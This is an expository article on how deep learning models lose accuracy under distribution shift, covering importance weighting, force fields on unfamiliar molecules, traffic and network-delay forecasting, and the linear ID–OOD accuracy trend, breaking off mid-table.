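# How Deep Learning Models Fail When Deployment Data Differ from Training Data, and How Far the Failure Can Be Predicted

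## Kinds of distribution shift and what it means to predict failure

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are functions built in many layers with a large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. People then apply the network to data from a different place or time, such as scans from another hospital or next year's satellite photographs. Any difference between these data and the training data is called distribution shift, and it often reduces accuracy. Chemists have seen this with larger molecules, and traffic engineers with unfamiliar road networks.

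Distribution shift does not always lower accuracy. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, from tumour slides to program code. Models trained by standard methods were substantially less accurate on the shifted part of each, but the datasets had been chosen because they showed this drop. The paper also lists shifts that caused no drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations. Knowing that a shift exists is therefore not enough to tell whether a model will fail. Users want to know which shifts will lower accuracy and by how much, preferably in advance.

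### Distributions and the ways they change

A distribution here assigns a probability to every pair of an input $x$ and its correct answer, or label, $y$. Training examples come from the training distribution, and the cases that come up in use come from the deployment distribution. To measure in-distribution (ID) accuracy, researchers hold back some examples from the training distribution, run the trained model on them and calculate the share it gets right. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same measure on examples from a different distribution. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) stress in *Accuracy on the Line* that a good ID score is evidence of good performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution.

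Any such distribution can be written as $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely each label is for a given input. Covariate shift changes $P(x)$ but not $P(y \mid x)$. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), illustrates it with a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons of them. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

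A shift of this kind can do harm because many wrong rules also fit the training data, though a model that had learned the right rule would still give right answers. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an example from the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. The people who wrote the training examples often created contradictions by adding "not" or "never". Models learned to associate negation with contradiction, and they failed on sentences where negation did not signal a contradiction. A link that holds in training but fails in deployment is called a spurious correlation.

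Concept shift changes $P(y \mid x)$, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, and two professional translators may follow different conventions for the same sentence. No rule fitted to the old answers can be right about the new ones, and the usual cure is to collect new labels. Label shift works from the other end: the proportions of the answers change while the inputs that go with each answer stay as they were. During an epidemic more patients have the disease, but the disease produces the same symptoms as before. (A cough is then stronger evidence of illness than it used to be, so label shift usually moves $P(y \mid x)$ too.)

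Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected at least six names for the general phenomenon and found one paper that defines covariate shift as a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the opposite of the common usage. They also note that both factors can change at once, a case they considered impossible to solve at the time.

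Koh and colleagues write the training data as a mixture of domains, $P_{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$, where a domain $d$ might be a hospital or a region and $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is its share of the data. In a subpopulation shift, the shares change but the domains stay the same. An average can hide large differences in accuracy between groups. For example, a model for classifying land use from satellite images reached 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so its overall accuracy depends heavily on the share of the user's images that come from Africa. Deploying a model on domains absent from training, such as a new hospital, is harder.

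The problem is harder when the training and deployment distributions differ in support, the set of inputs that a distribution can produce. The textbook describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. The two groups were easy to tell apart because they also differed in age, hormones, diet and exercise. Healthy older men, whom the test had to clear, were outside the support of the training data.

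In size shift, the inputs in deployment are often larger than those in training, for instance graphs with more nodes or texts with more words. A model that stays accurate on the larger inputs has achieved size generalisation, called length generalisation when the inputs are sequences. Models are often trained on small inputs because correct answers for larger ones take longer to obtain. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) reports that the standard quantum-chemical calculation takes about an hour for a molecule with nine atoms heavier than hydrogen, and up to eight hours for one with seventeen. The roughly 134,000 molecules in its training collection have at most nine such atoms. In complexity shift, deployment problems need more steps or have more interacting parts. Size and complexity usually increase together, but not always. Finding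 the largest number in a list of a thousand is easy despite the list's length, while a three-line logic puzzle may take twenty steps.

### How graph networks and transformers process inputs of any size

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms and bonds or junctions and roads. Gilmer and colleagues showed that at least eight earlier designs for such data fit one scheme, message passing, and Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, still define graph neural networks (GNNs) by it. Each node $v$ starts with a list of numbers $h_v$, its state, which might encode the type of atom. In every round the network computes a message from each neighbour $w$, adds the messages up and updates the state:

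$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v \leftarrow U(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours, $e_{vw}$ describes the edge, and $M$ and $U$ are functions learned in training. *DGL-LifeSci* (2021), which describes a software toolkit for molecules, explains that after $k$ rounds a node's state reflects everything within $k$ steps of it. To produce one output for the whole graph, a readout function pools the final states, often by summing them, so that the order of the nodes does not affect the result.

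A GNN applies the same $M$ and $U$ at every node, so it can run on a graph of any size, but its predictions may be wrong on sizes it wasn't trained on. A sum over ten times as many nodes can be ten times as large, and the last layers then receive values unlike any in training. *GraphUniverse* (2025) tested the effect of size by training models on synthetic graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and testing them on graphs of up to 700. Performance fell by only about 2% on a local task, assigning each node to its community. When the task was to count the triangles in the whole graph, one standard message-passing network succeeded at the training sizes but failed on larger graphs, while two designs with more global components continued to perform well.

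A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and supplies information about the token's position. Each layer then passes information between tokens by attention. It computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from each token's vector. The match between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key determines a weight, $a_{ij} \propto \exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Token $i$'s weights add up to one, and it receives the average of the values under those weights. In most language models, a token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. A small network processes the result, and each later layer repeats these steps. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Like a GNN, a transformer can take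 larger inputs than it had in training, up to any limit set by how it handles positions. But in a longer text, some positions are new to the model, and the attention weights, which still add up to one, are spread over more tokens.

### Importance weighting, with a worked example

Suppose a model answers 95% of small inputs and 60% of large inputs correctly, and the proportions of the two sizes swap between training and deployment.

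| Inputs | Share in training | Share in deployment | Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 10% | 95% | 1/9 |
| Large | 10% | 90% | 60% | 9 |

Accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.915$. In deployment it is $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.60 = 0.635$. Accuracy falls by 28 percentage points even though the model and the correct answer to each input stay the same.

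Importance weighting recovers the lower figure from the training data. It gives each held-out example a weight equal to its probability in deployment divided by its probability in training, which is 1/9 for a small input and 9 for a large one. Among 1,000 held-out examples, the model gets 855 of the 900 small ones and 60 of the 100 large ones right. The weighted count of correct answers is $855/9 + 60 \times 9 = 95 + 540 = 635$, or 63.5% of the 1,000.

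The ratio comes from *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), which used it to fit models. With enough data, it is the best weight if the chosen family of models cannot express the true relationship, but unweighted fitting is better if the family can. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) used the ratio to evaluate models. Averaging the weighted error over training inputs multiplies it by $P_{\text{train}}(x)$, which cancels the denominator of the weight and leaves the average error over deployment inputs. This works for any model and any measure of error, including a count of wrong predictions. One simulation centred the training inputs at 1 and the test inputs at 2, and used held-out error to choose a setting of the fitting method. Choosing by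 ordinary held-out error gave a mean test error of 0.356, choosing by the weighted version gave 0.077, and the best possible choice would have given 0.069.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The 63.5% depends almost entirely on the hundred large examples, so its standard error is about 4.4 points, compared with 0.8 for the unweighted figure. The weights may also be unknown. The textbook chapter estimates them by training a second classifier to tell training inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs, using equal numbers of each. The classifier's odds that an input came from deployment are then used as that input's weight. In the example, a large input is nine times as likely to come from deployment as from training, so the odds are 9 to 1 and the weight is 9.

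If large inputs never occur in training, the method can't estimate deployment accuracy. The weight becomes 0.9 divided by zero, and there is no held-out large example to apply it to. Accuracy on large inputs could be anything from 0 to 100%, so deployment accuracy could be anywhere from 9.5% to 99.5%. The same problem can go unnoticed within a category. If "large" meant a hundred nodes in training but means ten thousand in deployment, the weight is still 9, but the 60% accuracy measured on hundred-node inputs is irrelevant. Sugiyama and colleagues state that they deal with "weak" extrapolation, into regions where training examples are few but present.

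Adding a few larger examples to the training set can reduce errors caused by a size gap between training and test data. In *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026), adding 1% synthetic graphs, on average twice the size of the originals, consistently reduced error where that gap was widest. The gains on three real benchmarks were modest and uneven.

### Three tasks under one name

"Predicting failure" can mean forecasting it before any deployment data exist, using the model, the training data and perhaps some idea of what the deployment data will be like. Someone who knew that nine inputs in ten would be large could have worked out the 63.5% in advance, but only because the training data contained large inputs of the same kind. Without such inputs, the forecast must rely on a theory of what the model has learned, or on how other models have performed under similar shifts.

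When deployment inputs arrive without labels, the task becomes performance estimation. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines this as using a trained model, a labelled set of held-out training data and an unlabelled set from deployment to estimate the model's accuracy on the deployment set, or at least to compute a score that rises and falls with it. One method is importance weighting. Another sets a threshold on the model's confidence and takes the share of deployment inputs above it as the estimated accuracy. Under label shift, the new class proportions can be found by solving a set of linear equations, using the model's known pattern of confusions between classes and how often it now predicts each class. All these methods depend on an assumption about the shift. A pure concept shift does not change the distribution of inputs, so unlabelled data cannot reveal it.

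A few labelled examples from deployment turn the task into ordinary sampling. With 100 randomly chosen deployment inputs and their correct answers, the estimate in the worked example would have a standard error of about 4.8 points, whatever kind of shift had occurred. However, the labels cost money, and they become available only when the model is in use or close to it. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) divides methods for coping with covariate shift in a similar way, by whether the developer has labelled, unlabelled or no deployment data.

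### Four views of what can be predicted

One view, based on regularities that Miller and colleagues report, is that a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on new data closely enough for practical use. A second view, reflected in the theorems of Wittig and colleagues, is that transfer depends on the rule the model has learned, so a model whose rule is correct at every size will stay accurate at every size. A third is that broad training data and larger models will remove most shifts, because little in deployment will then be unfamiliar. A fourth view, opposed to the other three, is that nothing is guaranteed without assumptions about how deployment data may differ from training data.

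## Failures on larger molecules and unfamiliar traffic networks

When chemists and network engineers apply models trained on small cases to larger or less familiar ones, errors often grow several times over. Some models, however, stay accurate on inputs many times larger than any in training. An account of how far failure can be predicted has to explain both results.

### Force fields on unfamiliar molecules

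A force field takes the elements and positions of a group of atoms and gives their potential energy and the force on each atom. Simulation programs use the forces to move the atoms slightly, then repeat the calculation, often millions of times. Density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-chemical method, gives accurate forces but is slow, so researchers train neural networks to reproduce its results. Most of these networks are GNNs in which an edge joins any two atoms closer than a fixed cutoff distance.

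Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, tested four of the largest open models.

| Model | Parameters | Training structures | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-OFF | 4.7 million | 951,000 | 10,000 new molecules |
| MACE-MP | 15 million | 1.5 million | Its own training data |
| EquiformerV2 | 150 million | Over 100 million | A validation set built to be OOD |
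| JMP | 240 million | Over 100 million | A held-out test set |

They counted a system as OOD if its size, its typical force or its pattern of connections lay more than one standard deviation from the training mean. Force errors on such systems were 2 to 10 times larger, with MACE-OFF at the upper end. The threshold is loose, because nearly a third of the training data lies beyond it if a measure follows a bell curve, so many of these failures involve only moderately unusual molecules. The MACE-MP result is weaker evidence about new data, because the model's developers had trained it on everything available. The model is less accurate on structures that were rare in training, and the authors expect a larger drop on structures it had never trained on.

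Kreiman and Krishnapriyan distinguish shifts in atomic features, in forces and in connectivity. Atomic features include the mix of elements and the number of atoms, so going from carbon dioxide to a system of 91 atoms shifts them. Forces shift when a model trained on relaxed structures is applied to strained ones, such as two hydrogen atoms pushed close together. Connectivity shifts when the edges form a new pattern, for example in a tetrahedral molecule after training on mostly flat ones. They isolated each shift for MACE-OFF by filtering out the other two, and the model's error rose in all three cases. It rose for molecules smaller than usual as well as larger ones, and for weak forces as well as strong ones, so large size alone does not fully explain the error.

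To measure connectivity, they used the normalised Laplacian matrix of the molecular graph:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if atoms $i$ and $j$ lie within the cutoff and 0 otherwise, $D$ holds each atom's number of neighbours on its diagonal, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A graph of $n$ atoms has $n$ eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, all between 0 and 2, which reflect how well connected it is. The spectral distance compares them with the average eigenvalues $\bar\lambda_k$ of the training graphs:

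$$d = \sum_k (\bar\lambda_k - \lambda_k)^2$$

Three atoms that all lie within the cutoff of one another have eigenvalues 0, 1.5 and 1.5. If the two outer atoms move out of each other's range, the eigenvalues become 0, 1 and 2. If the first list is the training average, the distance is $0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. For graphs of different sizes, the method pads the shorter list with zeros. The calculation needs only the positions of the atoms, so it can serve as a warning sign before anyone has computed the correct forces.

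### Two repairs at test time

Kreiman and Krishnapriyan also tried to reduce the errors without using DFT results for the new molecules. Their first method, radius refinement, tries ten cutoff distances for each new molecule and keeps the one with the smallest spectral distance from the training graphs. On the 10,000 new molecules, it lowered MACE-OFF's mean force error from 26.75 to 26.0 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per tenth of a nanometre). The method needs little computation, and it almost never makes a prediction worse because the original cutoff remains available.

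The second method, test-time training, uses an approximate force field that can process thousands of structures per second. The network has a shared body and two output heads, one for the approximate forces and one for the DFT forces. Training first fits the body and the approximate head to the approximate force field, then freezes the body and fits the DFT head. When a new molecule arrives, the method computes its approximate forces with the force field, adjusts the body until the approximate head reproduces them, and reads the final prediction from the DFT head.

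The method lowered the error of another model, GemNet-T, from 22.9 to 19.9 meV/Å on the same molecules, closing about 30% of the gap to its in-distribution error of 12.9 meV/Å. Many molecules improved slightly and a few improved a lot. With later fine-tuning, the model reached its in-distribution accuracy using 5% of the new DFT data, compared with half of the data without the method.

A harder test used a related model trained on only three molecules, aspirin, benzene and uracil. Its simulations of toluene and naphthalene were unstable, even with time steps 5,000 times shorter. After test-time training, they were stable and reproduced the distribution of distances between atoms. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan conclude that current networks are flexible enough to handle these shifts but that standard training does not prepare them to do so. The experiments are consistent with that conclusion but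 do not prove it, because the quick-to-compute force field also supplies information about the new molecules that was missing from the original training data.

### Property values beyond the training range

Chemists often look for molecules with more extreme properties than any known one. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict such extreme values for ten properties, eight of them from the collection of about 134,000 small molecules described earlier. For each property, it estimated how common every value was and held out the molecules with the rarest values, at the low and high ends of the range. Because the split is by property value, a held-out molecule can be as small as the training molecules, although for some properties the two groups also differ in structure. *BOOM* describes this as concept or label shift, but it isn't concept shift as defined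 above, because the correct value for a given molecule stays the same.

Across more than 150 combinations of model and property, no model did well on every property. Even the best model's average error was three times as high out of distribution as in distribution. The weaker models' predictions flattened out at both ends, so a plot of them against the true values has an S shape. These models correctly identified molecules as extreme, but predicted values near the edge of the training range.

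Results also depended on the property being predicted. For density, heat capacity and two other properties, some models were about as accurate on the held-out molecules as on familiar ones, but none were for the dipole moment or for three properties that describe electron energy levels. Antoniuk and colleagues suspect that the models' inputs lack the necessary information about electrons.

Pretraining on large collections of molecules reduced the ID error of three transformer models by 31%, 35% and 12% but barely changed their average OOD error. The models had learned from molecules written as strings of characters, mostly by filling in hidden parts of the string. In another experiment, a GNN was pretrained on one property of all the molecules, including those later held out, and then trained on a second property. Its OOD accuracy improved when the two properties were strongly correlated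 and got worse when the correlation was below 0.35. Including some extreme molecules in the training set was more reliable, improving accuracy for seven of the eight properties tested.

Models that did badly on familiar (in-distribution) molecules also did badly on extreme (out-of-distribution) ones, but a good score on familiar molecules did not guarantee a good score on extreme ones.

### Longer chains, rings and branches

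Hooven, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied chain length in isolation in *Extrapolation of Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Organic and Polymeric Systems*. Polymers are too large for routine quantum-chemical calculations, so chemists would like to train models on short pieces of them. The team used linear alkanes, unbranched chains of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached, from methane (one carbon) to octane (eight). They trained a separate model on each alkane, using 10,000 snapshots of the simulated liquid, and tested it on all the others.

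Force errors fell in two steps as the training molecules got longer. Models trained on ethane or propane typically had errors of 20 to 30 meV/Å on other alkanes, while those trained on butane had errors of 3 to 6 meV/Å. Butane (four carbons) is the shortest alkane whose carbon backbone can twist, so training data from shorter alkanes contain no examples of this motion. Errors fell again up to hexane (six carbons) and then levelled off. Some carbons in hexane are already three places from the end of the chain, and the extra carbons in longer alkanes have nearly the same surroundings as these. The pattern continued beyond the original range, where models trained on hexane or longer chains had errors of 1.5 to 2 meV/Å on decane and dodecane (ten and twelve carbons).

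The same models did worse on rings and branched molecules, with errors that usually settled at 6 to 10 meV/Å. Cyclohexane is a ring of only six carbons, yet the model trained on octane was less accurate on it than on dodecane. The carbon groups in the ring are at distances that are rare in straight chains. The branched molecules contain carbons bonded to three or four others, which no linear alkane has. This agrees with the theory that errors come from local structures missing in training, regardless of the molecule's size.

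Every model's energy predictions for the other alkanes were off by much more than 1 meV per atom, a common standard of accuracy. The predictions closely followed changes in the true energies but differed from them by a constant. Training software usually subtracts the average energy of the training set, so a model learns only the variation around that average and adds the same average back when it predicts the energy of a new molecule.

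For models trained on butane or longer chains, the constant was almost exactly proportional to the difference in composition (correlation 0.9997). The share of carbon atoms rises slightly with length, from 4 in 14 atoms in butane to 8 in 26 in octane. Hooven and colleagues fitted a straight line to this relationship and used it to correct the energies, which improved many predictions but left some error. Energies can therefore be extrapolated between the longer chains, but the correction requires reference energies for several lengths.

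### How energy errors grow with size

The same error per atom produces a larger total error in a larger molecule because the total energy is a sum over atoms. Suppose each atom's error has a magnitude of 0.01 eV. If all the errors have the same sign, the total error for $N$ atoms is $0.01N$ eV. If they are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and the typical total is $0.01\sqrt{N}$ eV.

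| Atoms | Errors share a sign | Errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 eV | 0.03 eV |
| 1,000 | 10 eV | 0.32 eV |

The two cases differ by a factor of about three with ten atoms and about 32 with a thousand. Forecasting the error on large molecules therefore requires knowing both the average error on small ones and whether the errors share a sign, as they did in the uncorrected alkane energies.

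Forces are less vulnerable to this problem. The force on an atom is the rate at which the energy changes as the atom moves, so adding a constant to the energy does not affect it. A simulation of one large molecule could run correctly even if its total energy were wrong by a constant 10 eV, but comparing that energy with the energy of a different molecule could give a badly wrong answer.

### New combinations in recent universal models

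Developers of universal force fields hope that training on millions of varied structures will remove the need for a separate model for each kind of molecule. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of universal models, UMA and MACE-MP-0, alongside models trained from scratch. One of its five tasks was to train on alkanes with two to six carbons and predict those with seven to thirteen. Many models predicted the forces well, as expected from Hooven and colleagues' results.

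The other four tasks used new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a carboxylic acid group contains an oxygen–hydrogen part found in alcohols and a carbon–oxygen double bond found in aldehydes.

| Task | Training molecules | Test molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Mainly alcohols and aldehydes | Carboxylic acids |
| Fission | Carboxylic acids | Alcohols and aldehydes |
| Duplication | Chains with one acid group | Chains with two acid groups |
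| Combination | Chains with two acid groups or two amine groups | Chains with one of each |

Errors on the test molecules were often about ten times those on new snapshots of the training molecules. Fusion and fission create local arrangements of atoms that the training set lacks, so failure on them is not surprising. Failure on duplication is more surprising, because the training set includes the chain lengths and the acid group, and only the pairing is new.

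Even after long additional training on each task, the universal models were not meaningfully better than models trained from scratch. On the chain-length task, a MACE model trained from scratch was more accurate than the universal models. The best models on familiar molecules were not always the best on new ones.

Newer universal models can reach low errors on unfamiliar compositions. *DPA4* (2026) compares several of them on molecules whose compositions were held out from a training collection of about 100 million DFT results. UMA-M-1.1, with 1.4 billion parameters, had an energy error of 1.14 kcal/mol (about 0.05 eV) and a force error of 0.14 kcal/mol/Å (about 6 meV/Å). MACE-OMol, with 52 million parameters, had an energy error four times as large (4.56 kcal/mol) and a force error almost twice as large (0.25 kcal/mol/Å). Parameter count alone did not determine accuracy, since DPA4-Air,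 with 5.1 million parameters, matched the energy error of the 150-million-parameter UMA-S-1.1 and had a lower force error. The comparison covers only held-out compositions, so it does not show how much higher the errors were than on familiar ones.

Rare configurations remain difficult even when the elements are familiar. Kohata (2026), in *Generalizing Abell–Tersoff bond-order potential*, notes that universal models lose accuracy on structures such as highly compressed ones and can predict energy barriers that do not exist. Kohata's alternative builds some chemistry into the formula and learns only the details from training data. In the formula, atoms repel one another at short range, and an atom's bonds weaken as it gains neighbours, because more bonds share a limited number of electrons. On silicon, carbon, water and small molecules, this model was about as accurate as existing ones within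 the training range and more accurate at unfamiliar pressures and temperatures.

### Road traffic in later years

Road-traffic models predict the next readings of roadside sensors from recent ones. Most current designs combine a GNN, which passes information between sensors, with a component that tracks each sensor's readings over time. Researchers usually test them on data from the same few months as the training data. In *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) also tested the models on data from a year later, using the same Californian sensors and the same season. The table gives the mean absolute error in predicted traffic flow for three of their four sensor networks.

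| Model | PEMS08, 2016 | PEMS08, 2017 | PEMS04, 2018 | PEMS04, 2019 | PEMS03, 2018 | PEMS03, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWNet | 14.55 | 34.86 | 18.53 | 33.16 | 14.37 | 16.14 |
| AGCRN | 14.90 | 48.57 | 19.24 | 45.64 | 15.41 | 18.87 |
| STONE | 17.81 | 17.82 | 22.50 | 26.37 | 17.29 | 23.52 |
| GWNet with experts | 14.26 | 17.14 | 18.41 | 26.01 | 14.25 | 16.02 |

On PEMS08, the errors of two standard models, GWNet and AGCRN, more than doubled within a year. A simpler network that used only each sensor's own history had about the same error in both years. Wang and colleagues conclude that the relations between sensors had changed while the daily pattern at each sensor had not. A new highway or shopping centre could have this effect by changing which roads fill up together. Their statistical comparison of the two years supports their conclusion, and it shows little change in PEMS03,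 where the standard models also lost little accuracy. The conclusion depends on matching the sensors correctly across years, because a mix-up would harm only the models that use relations between sensors.

On the PEMS08 and PEMS04 traffic networks, STONE, a model designed for distribution shift, was less accurate than GWNet in the training year but more accurate a year later. On PEMS03, where relations between sensors had barely changed, STONE was less accurate in both years. Someone who chose between the two models by their accuracy in the training year would have chosen the less accurate one for the later year on two of these three networks.

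The "experts" in the last row refer to a remedy from Wang and colleagues, who divide the day into periods with different relations between sensors and learn a graph generator for each period. When deployed, the model mixes the generated graphs according to the current readings. During training, it learns to do this by reconstructing one period's graph from those of the other periods. The method removed most of GWNet's added error on PEMS08 and about half on PEMS04.

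The experts helped less with traffic speeds in New York. GWNet's error there rose from 4.77 in 2019 to 6.79 in 2020 and 7.41 in 2021, then fell to 5.99 in 2022. The experts lowered each of the last three figures by only about 0.3. The fall in 2022 also shows that time since training is a poor measure of how far the data have shifted.

Later work has made it faster to adapt a model once new data arrive. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Prompt Learning for Traffic Forecasting*, leave the trained model unchanged and place a small network in front of it that adjusts the incoming readings. They train only this network, which contains less than 2% of the parameters, on a limited amount of labelled new data. Accuracy was on average 3–6% better than with other fine-tuning methods, and adaptation was 2 to 46 times faster. However, the method can be used only after some of the new traffic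 has been recorded.

### Computer networks larger than those in training

Before changing the routing in a computer network, engineers want to know how the change would affect delays. Simulators can estimate this by following every packet of data, but they are slow. *Graph Neural Networks for Communication Networks* (2021) reports that simulating a 50-node network took more than ten minutes on average, compared with 65 milliseconds for RouteNet, a GNN. RouteNet takes the network's layout, traffic and routes as input and keeps a state for every link and path.

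Early results were promising over a modest range of sizes. *Unveiling the potential of Graph Neural Networks for network modeling and optimization* (2019) describes accurate estimates on a 24-node network after training on a 14-node one, though this version of the model required all links to have the same capacity. *RouteNet* (2019) extended the range to 50 nodes. Both papers state that accuracy should be better when the layout, routing and traffic resemble the training data. The 2021 review reports a test on a new layout rather than a larger network. RouteNet, trained on networks of 14 and 50 nodes, had an error below 3% on a third network, compared with about 35% for another model.

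The Graph Neural Networking Challenge of 2021 asked participants to train models on networks of up to 50 nodes and predict delays in networks of up to 300 (*Scaling Graph-based Deep Learning models to larger networks*, 2021). According to *QT-Routenet* (2022), which describes the winning entry, the organisers had confirmed that RouteNet was much less accurate on larger graphs.

*RouteNet-Gauss* (2025) gives two reasons why larger networks are difficult. Their links usually have higher capacities and carry more traffic, and their paths are longer. A queue of 100,000 bits takes 10 milliseconds to clear on a link running at 10 megabits per second, but only 0.1 milliseconds at 1,000 megabits per second. A model trained to predict delays on slow links has no examples of such short delays.

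*RouteNet-Erlang* (2022) avoids this by predicting how full each queue is and calculating the delay from that. Fullness has the same range on links of any speed, and the delays can be added up along a path of any length. The average error was 4.5% on networks of 50 to 99 nodes, the sizes closest to those in training. A model based on queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, had an error of 12.6% even on traffic with the simple random timing that the theory often assumes. Accuracy was lower on larger networks, and the tests stopped at 300 nodes because the simulator that supplied the correct answers became too slow.

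Other designs also build in knowledge of how networks behave. *QT-Routenet* starts from the predictions of queueing theory and trains a GNN to correct them. *RouteNet-Fermi* (2022) trained on networks of 5 to 10 nodes and reports accurate predictions on networks 30 times larger. *RouteNet-Gauss* was trained on measurements from real hardware with 5 to 8 nodes and also remained accurate on much larger networks.

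These are some of the clearest successes in size generalisation, and they support the view that transfer depends on the rule a model has learned. But the engineers already knew part of the rule, because the relation between waiting data, link capacity and delay is the same in a network of any size. The GNN had to learn only how queues fill up. Road traffic has no equally simple rule for how a new shopping centre will change the relations between sensors.

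### Local and whole-graph tasks

How well a model works on larger graphs also depends on the task. In the *GraphUniverse* experiments described earlier, models still assigned nodes to communities well on larger graphs, but a standard message-passing network could no longer count triangles. The two designs that could still count triangles use information from across the graph, which made their accuracy on communities fall slightly more than that of the purely local designs.

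Another experiment varied the share of edges that join nodes in the same community. The same increase in this share could lower a model's accuracy if the training graphs had few such edges and raise it if they had a moderate number. The size of a shift is therefore not enough to predict whether accuracy will rise or fall.

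## The view that accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data

If the size of a shift doesn't determine how much accuracy a model loses, other models' results under the same shift may predict the loss better. The idea comes from image classification, where researchers noticed that very different models lose accuracy in a regular way.

### The ImageNet replication

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. For about a decade, researchers compared image classifiers by their accuracy on one fixed set of its test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, paid online workers to pick out those that showed the right object, and sampled 10,000. They also assembled a new test set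 of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures.

Every model lost accuracy, by roughly 10 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The models' ranking barely changed, as these five ImageNet examples show.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
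| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

On ImageNet, a model's accuracy on the new data was close to 1.11 times its accuracy on the original data, minus 20.2 points. For ResNet-152, this formula gives 66.7%, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%.

An obvious suspicion was that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning, so they should then have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less, because a slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old images brought more than a point on the new ones. (Tuning could still have cost every model about the same amount, which this comparison would not detect.)

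Recht and colleagues think it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. They knew what share of the workers had picked each photograph, and used this to draw three test sets from the same pool. The set described above matched the original images on this measure, and average accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. On a set limited to photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, accuracy was 3.2 points lower. On the photographs that workers picked most often, it was 2.1 points higher. Each set's results fell close to a straight line, but the lines were at different heights. A forecast of accuracy on the third set from the first line would have been about 14 points too low.

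### The probit scale

A straight line fitted to raw accuracy percentages can't hold over the whole range. The CIFAR-10 line, with a slope of 1.69 and an offset of −72.7 points, would give a negative accuracy for any model that scored below 43% on the original images. The fit improves on the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below $z$. The probit of an accuracy is the $z$ at which $\Phi(z)$ equals that accuracy. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, and 84% has a probit of about 1. The linear trend is then

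$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) = a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + b$$

Suppose a fit to earlier models gave a slope $a$ of 1 and an intercept $b$ of −0.5. To forecast a new model's out-of-distribution accuracy, one takes the probit of its ID accuracy, subtracts 0.5 and converts the result back to an accuracy.

| ID accuracy | Probit | Probit minus 0.5 | Predicted OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
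| 60% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 40% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.83 | 97% |

The weakest model loses 20 points and the strongest only 2, although each loses exactly 0.5 on the probit scale. We should therefore expect a more accurate model to lose fewer points, even if its developers did nothing to prepare it for the shift.

### How many shifts follow a line

Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern across more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. The table gives some of their results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in probit-scaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

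| Trained on | Tested on | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
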